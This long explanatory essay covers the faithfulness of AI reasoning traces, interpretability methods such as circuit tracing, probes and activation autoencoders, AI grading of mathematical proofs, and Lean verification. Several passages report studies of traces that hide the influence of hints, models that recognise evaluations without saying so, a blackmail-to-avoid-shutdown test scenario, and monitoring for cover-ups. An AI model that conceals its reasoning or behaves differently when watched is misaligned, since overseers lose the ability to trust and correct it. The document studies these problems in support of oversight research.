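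Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, ran the simplest version of the truncation test on newer models, comparing their answers with and without a trace on 100 school maths problems. The trace changed the answer in 54% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. When Mehta drew five traces per problem instead of one, the figure for Opus 4.5 rose to 89%. The same model produced the traces from the same prompt both times, so an increase that large looks like a fault in the measurement, and I put little weight on any of these numbers.

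A larger experiment suggests that a model's written reasoning affects its answer more when the task is harder. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a small model, Gemma-2-9B, had answered correctly. They altered one step in the written reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The altered step led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, where the model was usually right, 22.3% of the time on general knowledge questions and 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The kind of error they inserted made much less difference than the difficulty of the task.

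On an easy problem, a mistake in the trace is weak evidence against the answer, which would probably have come out right anyway. On a problem near the limit of the model's ability, the same mistake is a good reason to doubt the answer. A trace without mistakes is a weaker reason to trust the answer because, as *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes, even a model that needs its trace may be using other computation that it never writes down.

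### Which steps matter

A reader who can't check a whole trace will look for the important steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text shows which steps are important. They stopped a trace just before a given step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. They measured the step's effect as the difference between the two counts.

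In one geometry problem, the model twice paused to check its work, in sentences that read almost alike. The first suggested there might be an error in the problem setup, and this changed nothing. The second suggested the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That was correct, and the chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52% to about 94%.

Steps with a measurable effect were rare, making up 1.8% of all steps for the smallest model. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text, and the best judge reached about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the highest possible score on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a right one. The judges were all language models, and human experts might do better.

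A step can be essential to the argument and still have no measured effect. If the model writes the same necessary line in all 50 reruns, that line doesn't change the odds. A mathematician could correctly identify it as the key step in the proof and still be wrong about what led the model to its answer.

The same method shows how a hint affects a trace. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of ordinary traces contained at least one step that changed the odds, compared with only 15% when the question included a hint. With a hint, the model still wrote out reasons, but in most cases its answer was already settled.

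### When the model needs its trace

A model can use a hint like "a professor says C" without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the hint. Several researchers have argued that this makes the hint experiment a poor guide to harder tasks. METR tested the idea with 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, a planted email said that the target answer was the solution to a brainteaser plus 4. In the brainteaser, a donkey eats 3 inches of pasta and has 8 inches left, so the solution is 3 + 8 = 11 and the target answer is 11 + 4 = 15.

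Among 21,272 traces where the model couldn't have used the clue without writing something down, METR found three that plausibly neither showed the working nor mentioned the clue. That is far better than the 25% and 39% above, but METR used a more lenient standard. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and gets 23. This trace passes because it shows every step, even though the source is invented. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to get models to use the clues, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

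Emmons and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A simple hint stated the answer, while a complex one might give it as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4, counting from A = 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

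With simple hints, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points. GPT-5.5's figure may be too high, because OpenAI supplies only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the summary may have left out mentions of the hint. The low figures for complex hints are also hard to interpret. Dhoot and Hao note that a model might not follow a complex hint because it can't work it out or because it is less inclined to follow it, and that the experiment doesn't distinguish the two.

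Whether a step is complex also depends on the model. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without writing out any working, but most of the other models couldn't. As models improve, they will be able to do more steps without writing them out, though they may still write them. In a further test, no model left more than 30% of the hints it followed unmentioned on any task, even when it could have managed without written reasoning.

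A long proof or a security investigation is well beyond what any model can do without writing, so the trace probably contains much of the reasoning. The model may still do some easier steps without writing them down, and outsiders usually see only a summary of the trace.

### Sound arguments that didn't produce the answer

A trace can be faithful but unsound. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong options, so even when the model acknowledged the hint in its trace, it argued for an answer the exam key marks as wrong. Someone who knows the subject could find the flaw without knowing about the hint.

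A trace can also be a poor record of the model's computation and still contain a sound argument. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a trace about a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model incorrectly works out the third side as 16, then a few lines later adds 13, the correct length, without remarking on the change, and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm. The 13 didn't come from the written calculation. A reader who replaces the 16 with √(25 + 144) = 13 has a complete solution, and its validity doesn't depend on how the model got there. Similarly, a published human proof seldom follows the route by which its author found it.

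If a reader can check an argument in full, it doesn't matter whether the argument shows how the model reached its answer. It matters when the reader relies on something outside the argument. If a model gives a correct derivation but took the answer from a hint, the derivation is no evidence that it will solve the next problem, just as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but cancelling the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. If the written reasoning reports that the model tested a formula on a thousand cases, the rest of the proof can't confirm that it did, so someone has to run the cases.

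The hint experiments suggest that readers should worry most about the influence of a person's opinion and the model's own earlier answer. Traces were least likely to acknowledge these, and both are often present when someone has been discussing an idea with a chatbot for an hour. That person can run the first half of the experiment by asking the question in a new conversation, without giving their own view, and checking whether the answer stays the same.

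## Can researchers check the reasoning by looking inside the model?

In the hint experiments, researchers work from outside, changing the question and seeing what happens to the answer. Anyone who has a model's weights can also record the numbers, called activations or hidden states, that it computes on the way to each token. The model has a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of these numbers for every token. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent and how they produce the output. Outsiders can do this with open-weight models, but for Claude, GPT or Gemini they depend on what the developers publish.

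### How a small Claude model added 36 and 59

In March 2025 Anthropic released two companion papers on tracing a model's computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic sold at the time.

A single artificial neuron often plays a part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to label. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neurons using up to 30 million units called features. Only about 235 features are active on a typical token, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 6. A researcher labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered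 the activity of later features, and draw the result as a graph from the prompt to the output.

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains two parallel calculations. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding such a pair, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the last digit determines the answer if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum.

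The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to need one. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write the total for *a* + *b*, measured from that threshold, as *f*(*a*, *b*) = *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*). Then

*f*(1, 4) + *f*(2, 3) = *f*(1, 3) + *f*(2, 4).

A feature that detected sums of 5 would need both terms on the left to be positive. At least one term on the right would then be positive too, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore can't detect a sum in one step and has to recognise particular pairs first.

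When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is a sound method taught in schools, but the graph for this longer conversation contained the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process.

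### Testing the graph on the real model

The graph describes the imitation network, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one test, they used the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

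When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6" in the addition problem, the model confidently answered 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. The 98 doesn't quite fit the simple account above either, since 88 also ends in 8 and is closer to the rough estimate of 92. They attribute the tens digit staying at 9 to other signals about the sum's size.

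The method can also catch an invented calculation. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that the user had calculated the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, though it is about 0.755 in radians. The graph showed that the model had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's working changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model always reached 8, whatever the user suggested. A hint experiment can show that a user's opinion changed the answer, and the graph also shows where the opinion entered the working. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example was artificial and that they already had a clear idea of what they would find.

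### How much of the computation the graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In tests on a smaller, 18-layer model, the largest imitation network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. When the researchers altered a feature, the effects in the two networks were similar one layer later but diverged over more layers. The graphs also showed what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. A later post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its work, partly explained why and confirmed some of the earlier hypotheses.

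Checking reasoning this way is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it took a few hours of human effort to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Each graph explains one output token, so a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs. Even at an hour each, that is about five years of full-time work.

Different tools also produce different descriptions. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation, as on a clock face. The interpretability company Goodfire describes an addition module that places numbers on several circles and computes a remainder on each. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 after dividing by 2, 4 after dividing by 5 and 4 after dividing by 10. Ameisen and colleagues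 consider their own features broadly compatible with the clock account. The differences may matter more for more complicated concepts. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that teams mapping the same model found different features, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to text logically unrelated to religion.

In October 2026, Goodfire gave a more optimistic estimate, that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" it audited in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, have one main function. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), called this an important update but no sign that researchers would soon solve interpretability. A reader with a complete list of what each neuron does still wouldn't know how thousands of them combined to produce one line of a proof.

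### Probes that predict whether an answer is right

A probe is much cheaper than a graph, and it answers a narrower question. Researchers collect activations from many answers that they know to be right or wrong, and fit a simple classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each activation *h* a weight *w* and adds them up:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*.

A high score predicts a right answer, and nobody needs to know what the individual numbers mean.

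*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) used probes on a small reasoning model as it solved maths problems. Before the model wrote an intermediate answer, its activations already contained information about whether that answer would be right, and the probes' predictions improved as the answer got closer.

*What Am I Missing?* (2026) used the Brier score to measure how well a probe's predicted probabilities matched the results. The score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The probe scored 0.157 on a model with 1.7 billion weights and 0.121 on one with 14 billion. How good these scores are depends on how often the models were right. If a model gets 80% of questions right, a forecaster who says 80% every time scores 0.16 without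 using the model's activations.

A probe can also score well by detecting which questions are easy. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose half the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy will have an AUROC of about 0.81, but it will do no better than chance at telling a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

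*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checked for this problem. Early in the reasoning, the activations added little to predictions across questions after adjusting for each question's difficulty. But they still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is the evidence someone judging a particular answer would want.

That experiment scored each answer with a probe that hadn't been trained on that question. This tests whether the probe works on new questions of the same kind, but a probe that works on school maths may have learned something specific to school maths. Unsolved problems are the hardest case because they have no known answers with which to train or test a probe. The probe has to be trained on problems with known answers, and it may not be as accurate on unsolved ones.

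A low score also doesn't show where the reasoning failed. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that labels recording only whether the final answer was right don't directly teach a probe to find the faulty step. To get better labels, its experiments reran traces from different steps, much as Du and colleagues did.

### Asking a model about its own internal states

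A model might be able to report signs of doubt in its activations, but it often doesn't. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), several experiments have found uncertainty in a model's activations that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

Conversation can't establish whether a model is describing its internal states or making up a plausible description. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey therefore added the activation pattern for a known concept to a model's activations and measured how this changed what the model reported about itself. Some models could sometimes report that a concept was present and name it correctly, though Anthropic hadn't trained them to do this. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* put the success rate at about 20% of trials for Claude Opus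 4 and 4.1, with less capable models doing much worse.

The value of such a report also depends on how often a model reports a concept that nobody planted. Suppose it does so in 2% of ordinary trials, and reports a planted concept 20% of the time. A report then multiplies the odds that a concept was planted by ten. The absence of a report multiplies them by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, so it provides almost no reassurance.

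Researchers who repeated the experiment on large open-weight models in 2026 found that the models could detect something unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model may therefore be more reliable at reporting that something has influenced it than at identifying the influence.

### Translating activations into words

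Another approach is to train a second model, called an activation oracle, to take the first model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained these models on tasks with known answers, such as predicting the words just before and after the point in the text where an activation came from.

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which followed in 2026, don't need known answers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that they consist of two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

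Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In one fictional test scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It refused, and its visible reasoning never mentioned that this might be a test. But The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context". Signs that the model recognised a test appeared in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the model almost never mentioned this.

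These descriptions need checking too. The autoencoders for three Claude models recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares lists of numbers and doesn't test whether the description is true. A description could identify an activation without correctly explaining it. An earlier system by the researcher Chalnev gives some support to this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

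*From Correlation to Cause* adds that the autoencoders produce false claims about the text the model was reading, and that further training doesn't reduce the rate. Researchers can catch those errors by checking the text. They can't check claims about what the model was planning or suspecting this way, so they have to test them differently, for example by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the description implies.

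### What Anthropic's team is working on now

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team shifted substantially towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

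One of the reasons is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes tools that inspect activations more urgent. The update says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the team mainly wants these tools for detecting and investigating misbehaviour, such as attempts to cover up disallowed actions. A mistaken step in a proof needn't involve misbehaviour, and a monitor for cover-ups wouldn't be designed to flag it.

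### A known mechanism can still produce a false conclusion

Tracing can show that a model used the reasons it gives. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, pain below the right ribs and mildly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the word wasn't in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested loss of appetite instead, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

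Looking inside the model would be useful to a doctor who worries that it has merely repeated a hunch. It doesn't show that the patient has pre-eclampsia, because that depends on the patient rather than on the model's reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the tools aren't advanced enough to justify trusting medical answers without a human expert.

The same applies to the First Proof answer that misstated a published theorem. A perfect trace of the computation might show that the model relied on the theorem as its answer claimed, but someone would still have to read the published theorem to find the mistake.

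## Can AI models check each other's work?

Another language model could look up the published theorem and compare it with the quotation in seconds. It could check the citations in hundreds of proofs this way before a referee finished reading one. But the checker's verdict is also generated text, and a model can write a fluent approval of a bad proof.

### When a model checks itself

The easiest check is to ask a model to look for mistakes in its own answer, but whatever led the model to a mistake is still there when it looks again. *QED* (2026) describes a version of this problem in a proof-writing system. When the prover and the checker worked from the same text, the reasoning became circular, so the developers separated them.

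Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This removes mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next, but it reinforces a mistake the model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. If it is asked five times, the right answer will be the most common only 32% of the time.

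Mehta also measured how voting affected accuracy on the same 100 school maths problems. Five votes raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 78% to 90%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.5's from 78% to 74.3%. Accuracy on 100 problems should be a whole-number percentage, so some results were probably missing, and a drop that small could be due to chance.

### A separate grader

A separate grader receives a problem and a proposed proof and returns a mark or a verdict. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs*, tested this on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and inserted errors that should cost a known number of marks out of seven, which gave them 48 solutions for experts and models to grade. They measured agreement as

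1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

where each gap between two marks counts by its square. Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance scores 0.

Two experts reached 0.76, while no model reached 0.70, even with a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53. Checking a new theorem is more like this second case, because a new theorem has no answer key. In a closer comparison, most models also marked too generously. Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 marks too many on average, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. The strongest current models may do better.

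AI judges make some of their mistakes because they assume the problem is correct. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes university-level problems that ask for a proof of a false statement. When a solver invented false algebra to "prove" such a statement, nearly every leading AI judge gave the proof 0.9 out of 1. On another problem, some solvers correctly showed that half of the statement was false. Gemini 3 Pro also gave that answer 0.9, and its stated reason for deducting marks was that the student had dismissed the premise.

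The wording of the task changes which mistakes a model makes when grading research proofs. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs that experts had already judged, most of them from First Proof. When a model read each proof as a whole, it caught eight of the ten flawed ones. The two it missed contained false mathematics that was unfamiliar to the model and looked rigorous. Sun then had the model write out every step in full and justify every outside theorem. It caught all ten flawed proofs but failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones.

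One of those three concerned a group that specialists in the area assume to be linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. The proof didn't state this, and the model would not assume it. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that AI judges of research lemmas also tend to reject proofs for imprecisions that a human reader would ignore. The model caught all ten flawed proofs, but with so few, its true miss rate could still be up to about 26%.

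Whole papers are harder for AI models to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* also includes a test on mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight runs per paper, the AI checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also flagged several other passages per paper, some of which may contain real errors the authors never noted.

The best result comes from *QED*, whose checker read 214 candidate proofs of research problems and accepted 17. Experts then accepted all 17. Both the prover and the checker ran on GPT-5.5, so a fresh copy of the same model can be a useful critic. The experts' verdicts on the 17 don't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

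### What a pass is worth

The chance that a claim is right, given that it passed a check, depends on the checker's accuracy and on the share of claims that were right to begin with. Suppose 5% of a batch of claims are right, and a checker passes 90% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are right, and 45 of these pass. Of the 950 wrong claims, 95 pass. So only 45 of the 140 claims that pass are right, or about 32%.

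If a second checker has the same error rates but its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, it passes about 40 of the 45 right claims and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones among the 140 that passed the first check. A claim that passes both checks then has an 81% chance of being right. If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 140 claims and the chance stays at 32%.

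Even a 32% chance saves a lot of work. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for the number of passed claims that an expert must read to find one right one. In slightly simpler notation, it is

1 + (1 − *p*)*a* / (*pb*),

where *p* is the share of claims that are right, *a* is the share of wrong claims that pass and *b* is the share of right claims that pass. In the example this comes to 3.1, compared with 20 if the expert reads everything. The price is that nobody reads the five right claims that the checker rejected.

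Real checkers can save an expert much less work. Nie and colleagues had models vote on answers to First Proof problems, and set the threshold so that the vote rejected no more than 5% of the valid ones. The vote still passed between 57% and 64% of the invalid ones. They deliberately chose weak models to imitate problems beyond a checker's ability. If 5% of claims were right, an expert who relied on the worse of these votes would read about 14 passed claims to find each right one.

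### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom maintains a website that lists more than a thousand research problems left by Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. In December 2025, Google DeepMind tried its AI system Aletheia as a filter on all 700 that the site then marked as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia, which later attempted First Proof, includes a checker that reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

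| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems marked as open | 700 |
| Answers that passed Aletheia's checker | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and answering the question as Erdős meant it | 13 |
| Of those 13, already in the literature | 9 |
| Of those 13, seemingly new | 4 |

An answer that passed therefore had a 31.5% chance of being technically correct, almost the same as in the worked example. The other 137 gradable answers were fundamentally flawed. Nobody graded the 488 problems that the checker filtered out, so its exact error rates are unknown, but it passed at least 22% of the wrong answers (137 out of 625, if it was right to reject all 488).

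Fifty answers correctly solved the wrong problem. Aletheia didn't have the conventions on Bloom's site, so it often gave a technical term a different but equally legitimate meaning, which could make the problem trivial. A checker that also lacked those conventions would have no reason to reject such an answer. In one case, the site had copied the problem accurately, but Erdős's own wording was flawed.

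Checking whether a solution was already known took the project team longer than any other step. At one point nine of the solutions looked new, but the count fell to five in the paper's first version and four in a later one. The answer to one problem was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seemed unaware that they had settled a question of Erdős's. Another problem was a variant of one used in 2012 to select China's olympiad team.

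Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's reasoning traces for signs that it had copied the solutions it appeared to rediscover. They found none, but acknowledged that the model could have learned a solution in training. Their experts estimated that none of the five solutions initially counted as new would make a research paper by itself. The 13 successes also don't measure how often Aletheia can prove open conjectures, because most of the 13 problems weren't really open.

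### Adding more checkers

A second independent check is very valuable, but asking the same model repeatedly helps only a little. In Ospanov and colleagues' test with a marking scheme, taking the most common of 16 marks improved agreement with the experts by about 5% compared with using a single mark. Nie and colleagues found that extra votes soon stopped catching more invalid proofs. More votes give a better estimate of how often a model rejects a proof, but they can't reveal an error the model doesn't recognise.

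Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they tend to be wrong about the same things. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on a labelling task with 1,000 items. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never take the total past 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would all have failed on fewer than one.

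In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had guessed among the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. A model that marks another's answers will therefore sometimes accept a wrong one because it would have made the same mistake.

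AI models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different companies when they judged which of two answers was better. The correlation between Gemini models was 0.40, so using models from different companies didn't reduce shared errors. Pairing a leading model with an open-weight model did, although the more independent panels weren't always more accurate.

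With a correlation of 0.42, the second checker in the worked example would pass nearly half of the wrong claims that the first had passed, instead of a tenth. A claim that passed both would have a 48% chance of being right, down from 81%. The 0.42 figure can't be assumed to hold for proofs, since choosing the better of two answers is a different task, but the example shows how quickly the benefit of a second opinion shrinks as the correlation rises.

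First Proof offers a small example. Public models answered two of its problems correctly in February. Howlett reported that outsiders tried to beat that result by building networks of models to find one another's mistakes, and that all these efforts together solved one more problem.

### Models that argue before a judge

In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge, human or AI, decides between them. Each side is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge has to settle only a few specific points. Two recent systems use parts of this design, but neither lets the two sides answer each other.

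Ospanov and colleagues had a model write a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then judged how fair the defences were, and the software ran more rounds on the uncertain ones. Using this method instead of a vote of 16 raised agreement with the experts from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a correct solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade a proof of something new.

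Nie and colleagues' system doesn't need either. One part searches for errors, first in the whole proof and then in smaller and smaller pieces. Another part examines one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging an alleged error is much easier than judging a whole proof. On First Proof answers, one model's AUROC was 0.90 for alleged errors and 0.68 for whole proofs, where 0.5 is chance. With the same 5% limit on rejecting valid proofs, the share of invalid proofs that the system passed fell from 64% to 42%.

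A full debate would also let the sides reply to each other, which could make the check less reliable if the judge simply prefers the more persuasive side. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, hurried human readers approved more wrong answers after training made the model better at winning approval.

### The price of a check and the errors it finds

The case for AI checkers rests partly on cost. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) estimates that checking every proof in its benchmark with GPT-5.4 would cost about $4,800. An open-weight model checked them in under an hour on computers the researchers already had. The two models disagreed on 17 proofs, and the researchers found that GPT-5.4 was right on 13 and the open-weight model on four. Expert referees can need days to check a single proof, and few people are qualified to do it.

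AI checkers have also found errors that people missed. Nie and colleagues report mistakes in published research papers that the papers' authors then confirmed, as well as mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they examined. A specific error is more useful than a pass because readers can check it without trusting the checker, much as they can check a certificate. They can look at the false step or misquoted theorem themselves, whereas a pass doesn't point them to any particular passage.

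When one AI model checks another's work, a person still has to sort the real errors from the false alarms. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economic theorist's account of working with AI agents, treats every objection from the checker as a lead that a person must follow up. It also warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if the prover and the checker both accepted it.

### A verdict of "serious hallucination"

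In October 2026, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, Melissa Lee of Monash University asked a public ChatGPT model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the work. The model called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination" and advised against citing it without a full expert audit, she writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026). Lee doesn't name the result, give her prompt or say whether the model was right.

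The same arithmetic applies to a rejection as to a pass. With the error rates in the worked example, a rejection divides the odds that a claim is right by nine. If only 5% of such claims are right, the chance that a rejected one is right falls to about 0.6%. If 90% are right, it falls only to 50%, so a reader would need to know how reliable the release was before giving the verdict much weight.

The reader would also need to know how often GPT-5.6 Sol rejects correct papers. It might do so often, since Lee reports that a senior colleague found one of the papers unintelligible, and AI judges tend to criticize imprecise writing. A model may also reject a correct solution to a famous problem because its training text describes the problem as open. Anyone could test this by giving the model a few papers of the same kind that experts have already confirmed. Without such a comparison, the verdict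 is a reason to ask for an expert audit but very weak evidence that the result is false.

An objection that names a specific error is easier to check, but it doesn't always settle the matter. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes a dispute over an earlier OpenAI result, a claimed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes. A critique that itself appeared to be machine-written claimed that OpenAI's construction failed one specific condition. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted it, and others found an apparent error in the critique. Some people then asked language models which side was right and accepted the answer, although a specialist could examine the disputed condition directly. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks after the result was announced.

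## What does a computer-checked proof settle?

A language model's review of a proof can itself be doubted. A proof assistant, by contrast, is an ordinary program that applies fixed rules of logic to every step of a proof written in its own formal language, and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. The best-known one in current use is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for checking that software works as intended. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof. In 2023, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), to develop the program.

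Formalisation means translating a statement or proof into a language like Lean. Formalising a large proof used to take experts years. AI models now do much of this work, including for proofs they found themselves.

### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a complete proof in Lean that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1.

```
theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
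  have e : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [e]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The first line is the statement, in which *x* is a real number, *h* is the assumption that *x* is at least −1, and the conclusion follows the last single colon. The other lines are the proof, which factors the expression into (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), substitutes the factored form, and shows that the product is at least zero because both the square and *x* + 1 are.

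`ring` and `linarith` are tactics, small programs that fill in routine algebra. A tactic can have bugs, and a language model may have written the rest of the proof. This matters little, because Lean expands the finished proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each one, regardless of how fluent the writing is. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the statistical workings of a language model with the hyper-literal kernel.

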